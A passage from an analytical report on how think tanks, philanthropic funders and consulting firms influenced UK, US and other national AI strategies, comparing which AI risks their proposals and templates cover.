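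TBI was once less focused on adoption. In June 2023, about two years after Ellison's donations began, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test, understand and control advanced AI. Blair's co-author, William Hague, is a former leader of the Conservative Party.

Blair and Hague's summary of the risks covers at least seven of the twelve items on the risk list: chemical weapons, loss of control, disinformation, unemployment, market concentration, bias and privacy. They also suggested that governments discuss international bans on some capabilities, such as AI that copies itself without human help, and that Sentinel might help coordinate a slowdown. The PDF edition of *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) lists Westgarth as one of its four authors. He had therefore helped write a call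 for much stronger safety research before TBI lent him to the government to work on its AI plan.

The UK announced its own institute about five months later. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out what it was meant to do.

| Feature | TBI's proposal, June 2023 | The UK institute, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Test, understand and control advanced AI | Test advanced AI, research its safety and share information |
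| Loss of control | A central concern | One of four testing priorities |
| Bias and other social harms | Listed as risks, but not among Sentinel's three objectives | One of four testing priorities |
| Access to companies' models | By pledge at first, possibly by law later | Voluntary |
| Regulation | Adviser to a UK regulator, and later the "brain" of an international one | Not a regulator, and no responsibility for decisions to release models |
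| Money | Cites DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year for comparison | £100 million at first, then yearly funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030 if still needed |
| Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute | Would lose its AI work and the funding for it | A close partner |
| Staff from industry | One-year "tours of duty" in the government's AI taskforce | Secondments under discussion |

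TBI's proposal and the institute share the same broad idea, and both cover severe risks. But the government had already announced, in April 2023, the £100 million taskforce that became the institute, so the proposal cannot have been the taskforce's origin. It may have added to the case for making the taskforce permanent.

TBI recommended that the head of the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. Five days later, the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that Hogarth would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Governments rarely choose a chair and settle the reporting lines in five days, so the published report probably didn't cause the decision. TBI could have made the same argument privately beforehand, or heard what the government planned.

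The differences are more informative than the similarities because they suggest that ministers did not copy the outside advice they took on AI safety in 2023. The government rejected the parts of the plan that would have given the laboratory power over companies, kept the Turing Institute as a partner, and gave the social effects of AI a higher priority than TBI had. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the new body would cover everything from bias and misinformation to humanity "losing control of AI completely".

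The AI Security Institute later gained some of the access that Sentinel was supposed to have. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that it was the only body outside the US to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, lists cyber misuse, control and autonomy among its research areas. That list is further reason to doubt Meyer's 2025 inference that the institute was moving away from loss of control.

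TBI's emphasis changed more. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* quotes TBI's director of science and technology policy, Jakob Mökander, who thought the UK's best hope was to lead the world in adopting AI. *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (Harding, 2026) reports Blair's warning in September 2026 that politicians who failed to adapt to AI would bring "profound and compounding disadvantage" on their countries. Ellison was a donor throughout, so his money alone does not explain the change. TBI may have seen less need to campaign for a safety laboratory once the UK had one.

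### The Horizon fellows in Washington

In October 2023 the US news outlet Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a report on advisers who worried about severe risks from AI. It described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and that takes threats to human survival very seriously.

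Three senators who led on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal was then proposing that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay for such posts.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Raji also expected licences to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders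 have a policy interest.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct them to particular congressional offices. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share a worldview. The programme may therefore have attracted people who worried about severe risks without making that concern a requirement.

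Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money was the motive and said that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Several AI experts disagreed with Levine about who would gain from licences. Congress had not passed a licensing law, so neither side had results to cite.

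The offices' replies show why a list of placements is poor evidence of influence. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology. The fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Heinrich's office said that senior aides always supervised its fellow. An answer would have mattered most from Blumenthal's office, but it was the only one that refused to say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

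*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were also helping to pay AI staffers in Congress, through a science non-profit. The realistic alternative to a Horizon fellow in a Senate office might therefore be a fellow funded by technology companies, or no specialist at all. Zwetsloot said he hoped Congress would one day have enough experts of its own to make such fellowships unnecessary.

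According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, everyone who had finished Horizon's fellowship had remained in policy or public service. Founders Pledge advises donors and was arguing for giving Horizon more money to expand. If its claim is right, the programme has added lasting capacity, but it may also influence policy for longer than a fellowship lasts.

### RAND and the US executive order

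President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. RAND, one of the oldest US think tanks, had helped with the order. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity.

Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) presented RAND as an important influence on the order. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected the following week. His statement is unusually good evidence because he made it before the order became controversial, although chief executives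 have a reason to impress their staff.

RAND later gave a more modest account. Its spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, according to a letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements don't contradict Matheny's remark, since RAND's researchers could have made recommendations without him.

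The timing of RAND's contribution matters more than its size. An AI researcher told Politico, in a quote reproduced by the conservative site Liberty Nation, that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance by "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions". If RAND proposed making developers report on their models before the White House had decided to do so, it helped set the priority rather than just adding capacity by helping with the wording. RAND's own phrase, "initial recommendations", seems closer to setting the priority.

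But if RAND did influence the order, it probably added severe risks to what the order covered without displacing other risks, since there were also separate sections on workers, civil rights and privacy. In its letter, the Senate Commerce Committee instead complained that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies.

RAND's Jeff Alstott had also lobbied for licences. In April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed that the email was genuine and said the proposal was not yet final. It also said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

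President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so RAND's recommendations lasted less than 15 months as presidential policy. The UK's institute survived a change of government and later a change of name, which suggests that advice lasts longer when it leads to an organisation with staff and a budget than when it leads only to an order.

Critics also pointed to people who had moved between think tanks and the White House. Matheny and another official, Buchanan, had ties to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose largest donor is Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautions that such ties do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated the two men's opinions. The same caution applies to the ties of Gilbert and Westgarth in London.

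### Two opposite complaints

Critics of TBI think outside money makes governments care too little about risk, while critics of Horizon thought it made them care about the wrong risks. In both accounts, a rich donor pays for experts and a government short of specialists welcomes them. Both groups also suspect that large technology companies will benefit, but the commercial link is simpler in TBI's case because Oracle earns money when governments buy its systems. In Horizon's case, it was never clear that licences would help OpenAI or Anthropic.

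The main disagreement is over whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought it did. He told Politico that Congress has a short attention span for technology and might get only "one shot" at AI. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects.

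Official documents from 2023 support Hiday's view. The executive order and the plan for the UK institute both covered bias as well as severe risks, even though people worried about severe risks had advised both governments. His view is harder to accept for budgets and staff. A laboratory that hires another expert on biological weapons has less money for an expert on discrimination. The UK institute eventually dropped bias from its remit, though apparently for political reasons.

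The two complaints also rest on different evidence. Two TBI employees described the removal of material about risks, which is the kind of change that narrowing would involve. Nobody in Politico's article describes a Horizon fellow removing bias or privacy from a bill. The critics in that article predicted that severe risks would displace other subjects, but their examples were of new subjects entering the debate. The complaint about adoption is therefore slightly better supported, but it still depends on two anonymous people who were talking about TBI's drafts, not a government's decisions.

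People who wanted Congress to focus on existing harms also had access to lawmakers. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji objected that these groups had much less money and were less organised than Open Philanthropy's network. If so, the most attention may go to whichever risks concern the groups with the richest donors.

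### How to tell whether a secondee changed a decision

To prove that a secondee changed a decision, a researcher would need a record of what officials planned before the secondee arrived, the secondee's proposal, and the final text. Kyle's email about the data library is the most promising lead in the British material because the minister told officials to use TBI's work. A researcher could compare TBI's scoping paper with earlier notes by officials and with the plan that followed. It would be good evidence of narrowing if the officials' notes contained privacy safeguards that disappeared once TBI's paper arrived, and of the opposite if the safeguards first appeared in TBI's paper.

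Accounts by the people involved are less reliable. A secondee has a reason to exaggerate their influence on LinkedIn, and a ministry that has just faced criticism has a reason to understate it. Similar incentives apply to Matheny's remark and RAND's later statements. An account is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, for example if an official admitted that nobody in the department had thought of a risk until a secondee mentioned it.

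Horizon's fellowships could allow a better test. A researcher could track the bills and hearing questions of Senate offices before and after a fellow arrived, and compare them with those of offices that asked for a fellow but did not get one. That would be the fairest comparison, because offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably interested in AI already. Researchers have evaluated seconded experts in other fields, but none of the journalists' investigations includes such a comparison.

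Interviews are most useful for learning about events that leave no records, such as a joint retreat or a conversation about a draft. The 29 people who spoke about TBI are a small share of everyone who has worked there, and unhappy staff are more likely to talk to journalists. Their accounts are more reliable where people who worked in different countries independently describe the same practice. Even then, an adviser's staff can usually describe only what they proposed, because they were not present when ministers decided.

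Leaked drafts have a similar limit. The Ethiopian draft proves that someone at TBI wanted to test self-driving cars in Ethiopia, but not that the government ever considered it. Drafts would be much better evidence for the claim about missing risk sections, since the version history of a single TBI report could show who deleted its risk section, when, and which risks it had covered.

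## What the standard templates say about risk

Advisers do most of their work for governments in private, but many templates are public, so anyone can check which risks they cover. Two full guides by consulting firms and one firm's summary of a third all propose measures against biased, unreliable or privacy-invading AI. None mentions biological or chemical weapons, or attackers who use AI to break into computer systems.

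### The BCG and JICA playbook

BCG and JICA wrote their February 2026 playbook for governments in the Global South that want to design their own AI strategies. It has five pillars: policy and global partnership, competitiveness, "enablers" (skills and finance), infrastructure, and safety and governance. In the executive summary, they call safety "a core pillar". The safety pillar comes last and takes up two of the 31 pages, but the policy pillar is no longer than that, so the page count is little evidence that safety is a low priority.

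The safety chapter has four elements: ethical principles, regulation, institutions and technical measures. Governments usually take the principles from OECD or UNESCO texts. They can write new laws or adapt old ones, and they can create a new oversight body or give an existing regulator more powers. The technical measures are tools for bias testing, explainability (showing why a model gave a particular answer), auditability (letting someone check how a system works) and robustness (whether it still works when conditions change).

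BCG and JICA then put four questions to policymakers:

- Does the country need new AI laws, or can it adapt existing ones?
- Should it enforce responsible AI through binding law, voluntary guidance or co-regulation, in which government and industry share the job?
- How can it follow global norms and still reflect local priorities?
- Should it develop safety tools itself or get them from startups, universities and open-source projects?

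All four questions are about how to govern AI, and a ministry could answer them without discussing any risks. By contrast, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a planning tool for policymakers, asks whether AI will remain controllable and how effectively malicious actors will exploit it. Officials answering those questions would find it hard to avoid discussing the severe risks.

BCG and JICA do not mention AI that helps people make weapons, AI used in cyberattacks, or loss of control anywhere in the playbook. The closest they come is a box in a diagram labelled "Cybersecurity for AI", but this means protecting AI systems from attack. Their example is Indonesia, which is building cybersecurity standards into its smart city projects. They list human oversight among common ethical principles but don't explain what might happen without it. They also don't mention job losses, although they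 suggest job creation as one of the national goals for AI.

BCG and JICA only partly address two other risks, energy use and dependence on suppliers. They note that AI computing needs a lot of power and cooling, but they treat this as a supply problem and mention "green" computing centres in Indonesia as a way to cut costs. They also want governments to rely less on outside partners, through contracts that require joint teams and knowledge transfer. This is good advice about skills, but it does not address the danger of a whole country depending on two or three suppliers. They list the question of whether to obtain computing power at home or from global providers, but never discuss it.

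BCG and JICA are fairly even-handed about regulation, warning that a purely regulatory approach "may stifle innovation" and that a purely voluntary one may lack accountability. Their account of why safety matters is less balanced. They write that neglecting safety can slow adoption, provoke a backlash or expose users to harm, and they list harm to users last.

The progress indicators that BCG and JICA suggest may matter more than the safety chapter, because officials tend to work towards whatever their superiors count. One indicator is the "timeliness of ethical clearances", which measures how quickly reviewers approve a project but not what they find. For public reports, BCG and JICA suggest counting applications, startups, datasets and policies, but not accidents or complaints. They also recommend risk checkpoints at every phase of a project, because new risks can emerge partway through.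 A good team could use these checkpoints to catch a risk that the playbook omits, but only if the risk comes from the project itself.

### Deloitte, Oliver Wyman and ASPIRE

Eggers, Mendelson and colleagues wrote Deloitte's much older guide, *Crafting an AI strategy for government leaders*, in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, mainly for US federal agencies. They recommend diverse design teams and training data to reduce bias, privacy and ethics frameworks, and algorithms that people can understand. They tell leaders to reassure staff that AI will not eliminate their jobs, which treats job losses as a fear to calm rather than a possibility to plan for. They discuss using AI to detect cyberattacks but not to carry them out. One of their closing questions is "How can we manage AI risks?", but they leave each agency to identify those risks.

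Oliver Wyman, a US consultancy, produced its roadmap with the organisers of the World Governments Summit, an annual meeting in Dubai. The World Governments Summit's *AI* (2025) dates it to January 2025. The firm's summary, *Shaping AI’s Future With Government-Led Innovation*, lists four concerns: job losses, data privacy and security, bias and misinformation, and environmental impact. It recommends rigorous testing before deployment and says AI should always operate under human control, especially in defence and public administration. The full roadmap may cover risks that the summary omits, so gaps in the summary are weaker evidence than gaps in the other two guides.

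The table compares the three. "With a measure" means the text names the risk and proposes something a government could do about it.

| Risk | BCG and JICA, 2026 | Deloitte, 2019 | Oliver Wyman's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | With a measure | Absent | Named only |
| Influence and manipulation | Absent | Absent | Named only |
| Cyberattacks (severe if large) | Absent | Absent | Not in summary |
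| Biological and chemical weapons (severe) | Absent | Absent | Not in summary |
| Reliability failures | With a measure | With a measure | With a measure |
| Loss of control (severe) | Absent | Absent | Named only |
| Labour market impacts | Absent | Named only | With a measure |
| Human autonomy | Absent | Absent | Not in summary |
| Bias | With a measure | With a measure | With a measure |
| Privacy | With a measure | With a measure | With a measure |
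| Market concentration | Absent | Absent | Not in summary |
| Environmental harm | Named only | Absent | Named only |

Some of these scores are generous. BCG and JICA get credit for AI-generated content for one line about Indian research projects on deepfake detection and watermarking. Oliver Wyman gets credit for naming loss of control because it calls for human oversight to stop AI from making autonomous decisions with unintended consequences, though that probably refers to ordinary errors rather than a system that nobody can switch off.

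The BCG and JICA playbook covers little more than Deloitte's guide did seven years earlier. It adds deepfakes and energy use but drops jobs. The firms may have copied one another, or governments may keep having the same problems with bias, privacy and unreliable systems. Commercial interest may also influence which risks the firms list, but these risks are also among the best documented, and the table cannot show which reason matters more.

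Oliver Wyman's summary puts job losses first and cites an estimate by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that AI could affect up to 300 million jobs. Jad Haddad, who heads the firm's AI division, said at the launch that AI without guardrails could become "the biggest threat to privacy and democracy", according to Arab News' *Governments must build 'proper guardrails' against AI threats, report warns* (2025). These warnings do not fit the theory that firms selling AI services play down the risks, although a firm that helps design guardrails has some reason to talk about threats.

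BCG's own framework, ASPIRE, is too general to score. Its six headings are ambition, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem. Awad and colleagues write that regulation should protect citizens from harm, discrimination and "undesired use of AI", a phrase broad enough to cover both spam and nerve gas. They also observe that leading countries usually began with voluntary principles and became stricter later. A government with no AI rules could easily read this description of the past as advice to wait.

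Most of these guides assume that governments will adopt AI. Oxford Economics' *From ideas to impact* (2025), a newer guide produced with the consultancy EY, states that the question is no longer whether to adopt AI but how. That assumption is reasonable for a tax office, but a guide to adoption is unlikely to include advice to delay a dangerous system.

### UNESCO's readiness assessment

UNESCO's assessment starts instead from the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted and which the assessment helps countries apply. Awad and colleagues describe the recommendation as focused on human rights and inclusiveness. The assessment groups its questions under five headings: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technological.

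These headings are broader than a consultancy's usual list and give assessors good reason to ask about discrimination, privacy and unequal access. Cyberattacks could come up under the technology heading. No heading would prompt questions about weapons or loss of control, although a national team could raise either.

### How the Oxford Insights index adds up

Rankings can also work as templates, because a government that wants a higher rank will look at what the index measures. Oxford Insights, the consultancy that helped advise Mexico, publishes the best-known example. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) score 195 countries on 69 indicators and say the framework sets out what governments "should think about to be AI-ready". The firm also sells advice to governments, and its chief executive writes in the same edition that it has supported many of them.

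The indicators fall into six pillars, and each country's total is a weighted average of its pillar scores out of 100. The weights below, inferred from the published scores, reproduce the totals of ten countries to within 0.01 points.

| Pillar | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | A national vision, resources to carry it out, international cooperation |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | Computing power, technical networks, data |
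| Governance | 15% | Principles, compliance with rules, protection of rights |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | Use of AI and online services by government |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | The AI industry, skills, research, use by business |
| Resilience | 10% | Social, economic and environmental effects, and new risks to safety and security |

Action on severe risks would count mainly towards resilience, which makes up a tenth of the total score and also covers many other things. Preparing for severe risks can therefore raise a government's rank, but only slightly. If Jamaica, in 99th place, gained ten points for resilience and no other country's score changed, it would rise to 94th. Ten more points for infrastructure would take it to 88th.

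A country can also rank highly without doing well on resilience. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall with a resilience score of 43, below the global average of 48. Kenya, the only Sub-Saharan African country in the international network of AI safety institutes, ranks 18th for resilience but 68th overall. It is three places behind South Africa, whose resilience score is 30 points lower but whose infrastructure score is 21 points higher.

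Small differences in score matter when a government has made its rank a target. Vietnam's strategy aims to rank among the top four countries in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) for AI readiness by 2030, according to BCG and JICA, which do not name the index. Vietnam is currently fifth in ASEAN on the Oxford Insights index, about half a point behind the Philippines. It could close that gap with about two more points for infrastructure or just over five for resilience.

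The five points might still be cheaper to earn than those for infrastructure, which require data centres and power supplies. But if the index gives points for promises, a government could earn them by naming a risk without acting on it. Iida and colleagues found that 13 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa promise in their strategies to monitor AI risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them.

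The index pays more attention to risk than it used to. According to *Data Critique*, an online project at the University of California, Los Angeles, the 2024 edition had three equally weighted pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. None of them was devoted to resilience. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) goes further, assessing countries on whether they have AI safety institutes and on "existential safety preemption", meaning preparation for threats to human survival. A minister who wanted to improve their country's ranking in that index would have to take severe risks seriously.

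### The case for leaving severe risks out

There is a good defence of the consultancies' templates. A country that buys AI from abroad will mostly run into problems with what it buys, such as a benefits system that rejects the wrong people, a hospital tool that leaks records, or a contract that the ministry cannot get out of. A small team of officials can act on these problems this year, but it cannot test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and a chapter on such testing might take time the team needs for data protection.

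Moving too slowly is also risky. Wilton Park's *Harnessing AI* (2026) reports the view that in overstretched public services, the risk of not adopting AI is comparable to the risks of deploying it. Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy discussions, ran the event behind the report in partnership with Google, which sells AI. The point holds regardless of Google's involvement, because in a country with very few radiologists, patients may die when nobody reads their scans.

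This argument works well against excessive caution about a particular system, but it has little to do with severe risks. A country's exposure to a biological attack does not depend on whether its hospitals use AI. A country can adopt AI quickly while preparing for severe risks, although both take staff.

The defence also assumes that the templates' readers use AI rather than build it, but BCG and JICA ask governments whether to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. They discuss India's BharatGPT and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, and explain that such projects need computing power, good data and strong research. They do not advise testing the finished model for dangerous abilities. Regional language models are probably much less capable than the leading American ones, so the omission may do little harm for now. It would matter more to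 a government with larger ambitions, such as Ghana's, which wants a private laboratory to develop AGI.

Another defence of the templates is that governments can adapt them. BCG and JICA call theirs a "living reference" and encourage governments to revise it as technology changes. Wilton Park sorts countries into four groups and recommends a different order of investment for each. But it is easier to reorder or delete what is in a template than to notice what is missing, as Ghana's almost unchanged risk section suggests. Adding a line that tells governments to consider weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would take almost no effort, and governments that still left those risks out would at least be doing so deliberately.

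### Severe risks in countries that build no models

All three severe risks can affect a country that has never trained an AI model, but such a country can do much more about some than others.

**Cyberattacks** are the clearest example of a cross-border risk, because an attacker needs access to a capable model and a target, which can be in different countries. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* includes AI-assisted cyberattacks and incidents in critical systems among its ten priority risks. The OECD says AI can reduce the expertise attackers need and find weaknesses in systems such as energy grids, and it counts this among the risks already present.

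Some of the templates' advice could make a successful attack more damaging. BCG and JICA encourage governments to combine health, transport and farming data on shared platforms, which would give an attacker more to steal in one place. They also recommend privacy rules and controlled access, which would help, but a government that planned only for the attackers it already knew might spend too little on defence.

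A ministry could draw on GCSCC's *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, from a cybersecurity centre at the University of Oxford, just as it draws on a consultancy's work. The metric examines whether a country can assess the cybersecurity risks that AI brings and include them in its planning. This makes leaving out cyberattacks the hardest of the three omissions to justify, because the risk already exists, does not depend on where the model was built, and has practical remedies.

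**Biological weapons** can also cause outbreaks that spread across borders. A government without AI developers cannot make a foreign company's model refuse dangerous requests, but it can watch for unusual outbreaks, secure its laboratories and control the sale of dangerous materials. Much of this would be useful even if AI never helped an attacker. Health and security ministries normally do this work, so leaving it out of an AI strategy may be harmless if those ministries know that AI could change the threat. Chemical attacks are more local, but an attacker could still use a foreign model to plan one.

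**Loss of control** is the risk that such countries can do least about. They have no say in how a foreign laboratory trains its models and would have little warning if something went wrong. But they can decide how far to let AI agents run essential services, and they can make sure staff can operate a hospital or a power grid without the agents. These precautions would also help in an ordinary outage, so a template could recommend them even to a government that thinks loss of control is very unlikely.

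The defence is therefore right that most countries do not need to test advanced models themselves. But this does not justify leaving out the risks, because a country can prepare for an attack or an accident without knowing how to build the technology behind it.

### Why a gap in a template is not a gap in policy

A template can differ widely from a government's own policy, as Japan shows. The playbook its aid agency produced with BCG omits all three severe risks, but Japan ranks seventh in the world for resilience on the Oxford Insights index. Iida and colleagues also include it among the East Asian countries that either belong to the international network of AI safety institutes or have an institute of their own.

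A template can also lead officials to risks it does not name. BCG and JICA repeatedly recommend the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies set up in 2023 under Japan's leadership. Its code of conduct for AI developers covers biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber abilities and models that copy themselves. A ministry would find these risks by following the reference, but not by copying only the playbook's headings.

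Advisers may say more about risk in private than they publish. A public guide is partly an advertisement and has to be general enough for many clients, but a firm that publishes one might also give a defence ministry a confidential briefing on cyberattacks. A minister may also remove a risk from the national strategy even though an adviser's guide named it.

BCG and JICA published their playbook in 2026, so it cannot have caused a gap in Egypt's 2019 strategy or Vietnam's 2021 strategy, though JICA may have used parts of the framework earlier.

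## Comparisons of national strategies across countries

If a few advisers were reusing a few templates across countries, national strategies should resemble one another and omit the same risks. Researchers who have compared dozens of strategies disagree about how similar the texts are, partly because they compared different things, and few of them counted the risks that the strategies mention.

### Four groups that cut across the usual blocs

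The broadest recent comparison, Antoine and Chalmers's *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), covers 56 countries. It takes each country's latest strategy from x.Machina, a policy database the two co-founded, and scores it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. It then groups countries with similar scores.

| Group | Members include |
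|---|---|
| Balanced, leaning towards ethics and regulation (the largest) | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented, with an emphasis on climate and data | Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Colombia, Denmark, Ethiopia, Ireland, Italy, Moldova, Sweden, United States |
| Balanced, leaning towards the economy and public services | Argentina, China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru, Singapore |
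| Little on any of the eight themes | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

EU members are spread across all four groups, and China shares a group with India and Japan. The groups therefore do not match the usual division of AI policy into an American model based on innovation, a European one based on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state.

The grouping is only weak evidence against a single worldwide template. Clustering, the statistical method used to form the groups, sorts texts by their differences and can produce groups even when all the texts are much alike. The scores also measure emphasis rather than wording, so two strategies could share whole pages and still end up in different groups because one has an extra chapter on growth.

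The choice of document also affects a country's position. Antoine and Chalmers used the US Action Plan of 2025 and say that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map. The same problem could affect Mexico, because one database lists the consultants' report as the government's strategy and Antoine and Chalmers do not name the Mexican text they scored.

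The article's data could provide a rough test of advisers' influence. Rwanda and Ghana both worked with The Future Society and GIZ, so a researcher could check whether the two countries' scores are closer to each other than to their neighbours' scores. The article mentions neither country, but the full dataset is public.

The data would be less useful for finding risks that the strategies omit, because safety is not one of the eight themes. A strategy's scores would be nearly the same whether it discussed AI-assisted biological weapons at length or not at all.

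### Similar stories in Europe

European strategies look more alike in their arguments than in their priorities. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) covers 22 strategies from 21 countries in the European Economic Area, totalling 1,068 pages. Most of the strategies had the same elements, such as definitions, examples, opportunities, threats, goals and measures.

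The national strategies also used similar narratives. They presented good AI as serving human values, linked it to national pride or daily life, and then combined fear with hope to make action seem urgent. Belgium's strategy, for example, promised that AI "can set us free" and soon afterwards warned that the country might fall behind. Bucher and colleagues see "a degree of isomorphism" in this, a sociological term for organisations becoming more alike.

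The study looked for shared stories and deliberately limited its comparison of countries. Its computer analysis of tone still found more negative passages in Austria's and Iceland's texts than in many others, while Germany's text was unusually neutral.

The quoted harms are job losses, biased recruitment tools, breaches of privacy and losing a global race, none of which is a severe risk. But governments published all 22 strategies between September 2017 and February 2020, before ChatGPT, when few officials were planning for severe risks.

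One of the three researchers in Bucher and colleagues' study sat on three national drafting committees over six months. The team also interviewed three policy experts, and used both sources as context rather than as their main data. One adviser recalled that in one country "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric", which supports the view that governments shape their own strategies, at least in tone. The researcher on the committees could also have recorded who proposed or removed each risk, but the team was studying rhetoric and did not report this.

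Their informal observations fit another explanation, that officials use familiar stories to avoid blame. An unusual strategy may attract criticism from political opponents, lobbyists or policy consultants. Consultants might therefore make a strategy more conventional without helping to write it, because officials expect them to criticise an unusual one.

A gap in skills also recurs across Europe. *Policy initiatives for Artificial Intelligence-enabled government* (van Noordt, Medaglia and Tangi, 2023) coded 816 passages about governments' own use of AI in 26 strategies from 25 countries. It found many plans to improve data and work with private companies, but few to build internal capacity or provide funding. A government that follows such a plan will buy more from outsiders without gaining many officials who can check the work. The study examined barriers to adoption, not AI's harms, and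 its findings do not show whether consultants encouraged this pattern.

### Why strategies resemble one another

International bodies encouraged some of this similarity. In 2018 the European Commission asked EU members to have national strategies by mid-2019, but several missed the deadline. In 2019 the OECD published a report on what such strategies cover. UNESCO gave all its members a common list of ethical principles in its recommendation.

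The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists the strategy's five areas, one of which is reducing risk, and counts about 13 African countries with national strategies or draft policies. Two governments that follow the continental strategy will produce similar national strategies even if they hire different advisers.

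Advisers also help write these shared texts, as GIZ did with the *AI for Africa* blueprint. An adviser can therefore influence a country it has never worked for, and a researcher who looked only at that country's contracts would miss this influence.

Rankings also shape national AI strategies. Many states have made moving up an AI ranking a policy goal, according to Chatham House (2023). *Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023) argues that rankings push AI policy to conform to older ideas about economic competitiveness.

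Governments also share many problems. Any health ministry that buys an AI system has to protect patients' records, so two strategies with a privacy chapter may have nothing else in common.

Consulting firms can make national AI strategies more similar by comparing them for clients. PwC's *Policy Making & National AI Strategies* describes NAIS Radar, a tool the firm built to analyse the topics in these strategies. A client could use such a comparison to find a subject it had missed and another country had covered, but not a risk that every government had overlooked.

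Comparing exact wording is the best way to separate the influence of a shared adviser from that of the OECD or UNESCO. Phrases from those two organizations should appear in strategies regardless of the adviser, so a researcher could remove them first and then look for phrases that only one adviser's clients share. One possible example is "Responsible AI Office", which appears in both the Rwandan and Ghanaian strategies.

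### GDP forecasts as a trace of consultancies

Consulting firms' economic forecasts could be a more visible trace of their influence. PwC predicted in 2017 that AI could make global GDP up to 14% higher in 2030, an extra $15.7 trillion (Summerfield, *AI to drive GDP growth*). *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (2026), an Arab Monetary Fund study that uses text analysis to group Arab strategies, begins with McKinsey's estimate that generative AI could be worth $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year.

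No one seems to have published a count of how many national strategies cite PwC or McKinsey. Mackenzie, Radeljić and Heslinga (2025), in *Easy to read, easier to write*, call the uptake of consultancies' AI reports high, but they analysed the sources that consultancies cite and did not examine which governments cite the consultancies.

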